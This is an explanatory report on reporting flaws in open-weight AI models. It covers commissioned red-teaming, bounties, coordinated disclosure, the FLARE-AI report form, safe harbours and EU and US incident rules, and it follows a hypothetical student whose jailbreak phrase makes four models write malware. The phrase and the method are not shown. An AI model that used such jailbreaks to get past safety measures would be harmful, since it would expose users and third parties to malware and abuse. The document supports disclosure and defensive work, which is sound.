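OpenAI has a grant programme for cybersecurity research. Google offers targeted research grants and helped create an AI Safety Fund, which started with $10 million for independent researchers. Neither company describes these as grants of computing time for testing open weights, but a developer could offer such grants. Grants suit long searches that may find nothing, and because the developer chooses the recipients, it doesn't have to sort through hundreds of reports from strangers. But an unknown student is unlikely to receive one.

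AI21 commissions testing instead. Its process includes several rounds of attacks, with thousands of prompts for each of the 60 rules it wants its models to follow. Preferred Networks wrote that an outside organisation would test its models, but in another answer it said it was still only considering such tests. OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, before it launched GPT-4o.

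Commissioned testing is especially useful for open-weight models because it can take place before release, when a fix can still reach all future users. At an assumed price of $1,500 a day, the extra $28,000 that the bounty costs in the example would buy about 18 days of testing. If the testers found more than five valid flaws in that time, the developer would get more for its money than from the bounty.

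Hired testers finish their contract, though, and people go on using the model in ways the testers didn't try. Salesforce recommends bounties after launch to catch harms that earlier testing missed. AI21's testers may well find more flaws before a release than a bounty would find afterwards, but AI21 would still need a way to hear from a student who discovers one a year later.

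## Shared report forms, coordinators and legal protection for reporters

Suppose the student's malware phrase also works on models from three other developers. She now has to find four developers, learn four sets of rules and write four reports. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), for example, someone who finds a vulnerability affecting several AI services should report it separately to each company.

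Ruth Appel, a Stanford researcher, explains in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) that models with similar training data or designs can share flaws. Derivative models are probably even more likely to share the original's flaws because they start from its weights. A finder who reports a flaw to one developer can't count on that developer to warn the others. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw.

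### Who decides what counts, and who passes it on

In 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, a process in which a flaw is any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope that the developer has stated for its model. What counts as a flaw can therefore differ between products.

The developer states the model's intent and scope in an extended model card. Under intent, the developer explains what the model is for and gives measurable targets where it can, such as a malware detector wrongly flagging at most one harmless file in a thousand. Under scope, it lists known problems that it won't or can't fix within the next year.

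A report contains inputs, the outputs they produced, and an argument that these contradict the card. It can go through three stages:

1. The developer checks that the examples support the report.
2. The developer decides whether the behaviour contradicts the card. It can reject the report on statistical grounds, for instance if the finder picked a few bad answers out of thousands of good ones.
3. If the developer rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel. The panel can look at confidential data that the developer would not show the finder.

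Software would keep the examples from accepted reports and rerun them periodically, because a flaw that disappears in one version can return in the next.

Open weights suit this process because the panel can run the same files as the finder. The weak point is the model card. Mistral intended one of its base models for others to build on, but Cattell and colleagues considered that model's card too sparse for the purpose. A developer could also avoid most jailbreak reports by writing in the card that its model has no protections, which is close to one of the paper's own sample statements.

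To limit this, Cattell and colleagues would add common uses to the card even if the developer had not planned for them. A use would count as common once it passed a set share of users or number of deployments. An open-weight developer can't measure either for downloaded copies, so it would have to use a cruder measure, such as the number of derivatives made for that use.

The organisers tried the process at DEF CON, a hacker conference, in August 2024. Participants received detailed model cards and filed reports with statistical evidence, and an independent panel settled disputes. Longpre and colleagues consider this proof that the process is feasible. But it was a single event with a willing developer, and companies may be less willing to let outsiders overrule them all year round.

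In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues focused on getting reports to the right people. They wanted finders to use a standard report and have a safe harbour, and developers to run disclosure programmes that coordinate on flaws shared by many models. They also proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center, a public clearinghouse for known flaws and developers' responses to them. In April 2025 they were discussing a pilot of the centre with possible partners and planning a website for the standard report.

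### Twelve reporting systems compared

The website became FLARE-AI, an open-source report form that Longpre and colleagues presented in June 2026. Before designing it, they compared twelve existing systems. Only three accept anonymous reports, while nine allow public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organisations. The table shows some of the twelve, with FLARE-AI in the last row.

| System | Covers | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
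|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security form | Its own systems | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic | Its own systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google | Its own systems | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Any system | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Any system | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI | Any system | 15 | 53 | No |
| FLARE-AI | Any system | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

Someone who reports a flaw to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has to fill in at least 17 fields, many of them for the same facts. Also reporting it to CERT/CC brings the total to at least 30.

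Longer forms don't always collect what developers need. Claude, for instance, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its API or other companies' products, but most forms ask only for the model's name or leave these details to a free-text box. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms ask whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, although recipients said they need this to decide which reports to handle first.

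Of the four developer forms in the survey, one is from Anthropic, one is from Google and two are from OpenAI. The survey includes no form from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral, and no repository discussion page, so it is a better guide to reporting flaws in hosted products than in open-weight models.

Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Nine of the experts worked for AI developers, including one at Hugging Face, where one of the paper's lead authors also works. Most of the organisations were North American or European, and the list includes no Chinese or Japanese model developer.

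Finders asked for a short form, because too many required questions would discourage people from reporting, while recipients wanted enough detail to triage a report without writing back. Security researchers also worried that people would flood the system with reports that differed by only a few words in the prompt. They suggested software that recognises similar reports, but the team's summary of its main design changes doesn't include this.

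### What FLARE-AI asks

The form opens with three yes-or-no questions. The answers to the first two, about harm and bad intent, lead to one of four kinds of report:

| Harm already? | Useful to someone with bad intent? | Kind of report | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Hazard | The model gives too high a dose for a painkiller |
| No | Yes | Vulnerability | A phrase makes the model write malware |
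| Yes | No | Real-world incident | A reader follows the dosage advice and ends up in hospital |
| Yes | Yes | Security incident | A criminal uses the phrase to attack a company |

The third question is whether the flaw involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the form blocks the report and lists the authorities to contact, because possessing or sending the evidence may be illegal. Of the twelve systems in the survey, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on such cases.

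The form requires six items: an identifier for the reporter, the affected system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, and the time. Contact details are optional, so the identifier presumably doesn't have to reveal a name. Reporters with more information can fill in up to 30 fields, and the form shows only those that fit their earlier answers.

FLARE-AI saves the answers in a file as JSON, a common format for structured data, or JSON-LD, which also records how entries relate to one another, such as which company makes which model. A vulnerability database can import the file without anyone retyping it.

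The finder can download the file and send it herself. She can also choose recipients from dozens of developers, government agencies, coordinators and databases, and FLARE-AI will send them the file by email or through a direct connection to their systems.

Automatic routing depends on what the finder enters. In Longpre and colleagues' sample report, the description is about extracting part of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, but the affected-system field names only GPT-3.5-Turbo. Software that sorted reports by that field would not link this one to either ada or babbage.

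FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, so attackers have no single collection of unrepaired flaws to steal. This also means it can't serve as the public clearinghouse that the group proposed in 2025. Another finder who discovers the student's phrase next month can't look it up there.

### One phrase, four models

The student answers no, yes and no to the opening questions, which makes hers a vulnerability report. She names all four models, describes the flaw and uses the optional fields for her test details. She can also enter when she plans to publish. If she tested one of the models only in a volunteer's compressed copy, she should mention that, because the compression may have changed the result.

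She then chooses the recipients. The four developers need the phrase to reproduce the flaw, but it doesn't have to appear in a public database. Longpre and colleagues describe access controls that would give databases only the public information. Making a second file without the phrase would be safer still.

Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If *n* recipients each have a chance *p* of leaking the phrase, independently of one another, the chance of at least one leak is:

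1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each recipient has a hypothetical 2% chance of leaking the report, the chance of a leak is 8% with four developers and 33% with twenty recipients. In the earlier calculation about private notice, telling a limited group was better than publishing immediately unless the chance of a leak exceeded about 79%. On those figures, even twenty recipients would be acceptable.

Delivery is a bigger problem for open-weight models. FLARE-AI needs an official email address or a technical connection for each recipient, but a developer like ABEJA has no private channel for receiving the phrase. The volunteer who made the compressed copy is also unlikely to be on the list of recipients. Longpre and colleagues defer work on flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data, so FLARE-AI doesn't yet solve the problem of derivatives.

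When a report names a model on Hugging Face, the company could privately alert the owners of copies whose pages list that model as their source. It would have to build this feature, but it already controls the pages and helped design FLARE-AI.

The student could also ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to contact the developers. Unlike a form, a coordinator can look for a missing contact address and write again when nobody replies. Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers knew even less about CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE than about the developers' own forms. FLARE-AI may help simply by listing 15 places to report and explaining when to use each.

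Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs. The evidence so far comes from sessions in which security researchers used early versions to report flaws they had already found. The researchers pointed out confusing terms and missing options, which the team corrected. But they were already willing to report flaws, so the sessions can't show whether the form would persuade someone to report a jailbreak they would otherwise post on social media.

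### Legal risk on someone else's computer and on your own

Testing a hosted model means using a company's computers, which in the United States can raise questions under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. The company may also close the tester's account for breaking its terms of service. Stanford HAI describes a study of seven leading generative AI developers, none of which gave outside researchers comprehensive protection.

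The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek criminal charges under that law for good-faith security research. HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, warned that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. For example, someone who checks whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice may not be doing security research as the department defines it.

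The student avoids much of this risk by running the weights on her own laptop. She doesn't access anyone else's computer, and the developer can't stop her tests by closing an account. She still has to follow the licence and any laws that apply to what the model produces.

The licence is rarely a problem with the DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI models discussed earlier, because MIT and Apache 2.0 let people use and modify the files for any purpose, including attacks on their own copies. Meta's stricter acceptable use policy for Llama 3.2 forbids creating malware with the model or deliberately getting around its safety measures, and someone who demonstrates a jailbreak may do both. But the policy also lists where to report bugs and risky output.

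A permissive licence doesn't make every output legal. If a test produces child sexual abuse material, keeping it as evidence may be a crime even on a private computer.

### What a safe harbour promises

HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research on 20 January. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and to take no legal action over it. The company also grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports the researcher if someone else brings a claim. The protection covers tests for unintended output and attempts to bypass a model's safety measures.

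HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for software research by default in new programmes, but companies must opt in to the AI version. Adopting it doesn't change the programme's scope, so a company can promise not to sue people who find jailbreaks and still refuse their reports.

HackerOne also advises that a company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, or withdraw its protection afterwards. Anthropic's 2025 policy left that decision to Anthropic. The policy covered technical vulnerabilities in the company's systems but excluded adversarial testing of its models. Anthropic welcomed jailbreak reports at a separate email address.

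The HackerOne safe harbour applies only to AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. This condition fits open weights poorly, because the developer may own the rights to the weights but doesn't control the copy on the student's laptop. IBM's own safe harbour (2025) has a similar problem. It defines good-faith research as "accessing a computer" to test or investigate a security flaw, but the student is accessing her own computer and doesn't need IBM's permission to do so.

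IBM seems very unlikely to sue someone for testing Granite at home, but a developer could remove the doubt with one sentence that authorises good-faith tests of its published weights, including compressed and fine-tuned copies.

One developer's promise of legal protection doesn't bind the other three the student needs to contact. GitHub's bug bounty has a useful rule for this. Before GitHub gives an affected third party non-identifying details of a report, it notifies the finder and gets that party to commit to not taking legal action against them. It shares the finder's name only with their written permission. The student can stay anonymous with FLARE-AI, but then developers can't ask her questions or agree on a publication date with her.

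### The EU code of practice

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission starts enforcing them on 2 August 2026. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code's safety and security chapter matters only to the few developers whose models pose systemic risk.

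The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations, to train it. The chapter's lead drafters assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years unless the Commission raised it or found a better measure.

The code in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers to monitor their models after release. It gives anonymous reporting channels, incident forms, bug bounties, and watching software repositories and public forums only as examples of how to do this, so a developer can follow the code without offering a bounty or a private inbox.

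Signatories also have to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, unless a model is similar to or safer than one already considered safe. They may not retaliate against these evaluators for testing the models or publishing the results, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not misusing private data. Developers normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. They can give access by publishing the weights, but they select the evaluators from applicants, and someone who has only downloaded the model may not qualify for the protection.

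The code comes closest to requiring a private channel in its security rules, which ASIS International notes include secure ways for third parties to report security issues. However, these rules aim to prevent theft and unauthorised release of a model, and an open-weight developer no longer has to follow them for a model once anyone may download its weights.

The duties to report serious incidents continue after release. The developer has to send the EU's AI Office an initial report within a set time after learning that its model was involved:

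| Result | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

MLex (2025) reported in November 2025 that the Commission had published a template for these reports. If the wrong painkiller dose puts someone in hospital, the developer of a model with systemic risk has 15 days to report it after learning of the model's role. If the model's weights are open, the developer may never learn of that role unless the hospital, the patient or a deployer gets in touch. Under the code, developers should inform users and makers of derivatives about direct reporting channels, but only "if available". The student's phrase hasn't harmed anyone yet, so her report doesn't start any of these deadlines.

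The Commission's list of signatories includes Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta or ABEJA. A company that hasn't signed must still obey the Act if it applies, but can show that it complies in other ways.

### Which open-weight developers the thresholds leave out

A common rule of thumb gives a rough idea of who falls below the EU threshold. If a model has *N* parameters and trains on *D* tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the number of operations is about:

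6 × *N* × *D*

A model with 100 billion parameters, the size of PLaMo-100B, would have to train on about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵. Many of the largest open-weight models use only a small share of their parameters for each token. For those models, *N* counts only that share, so they can have very many parameters and stay below the threshold. A volunteer who fine-tunes someone else's model uses a tiny fraction of this computing power.

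The AI Act also exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so a developer above the threshold can't avoid the incident rules by publishing its weights.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. A developer above the threshold must publish a way for people to contact it when it releases a new model. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office must also let members of the public report critical safety incidents. These include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, but not an ordinary jailbreak.

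New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give developers of the most advanced models with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A volunteer such as reeducator falls far below these thresholds, and ABEJA almost certainly does too. SoftBank's revenue is much higher than $500 million, but neither state's law would apply to it unless it also trained a model large enough to count as frontier AI.
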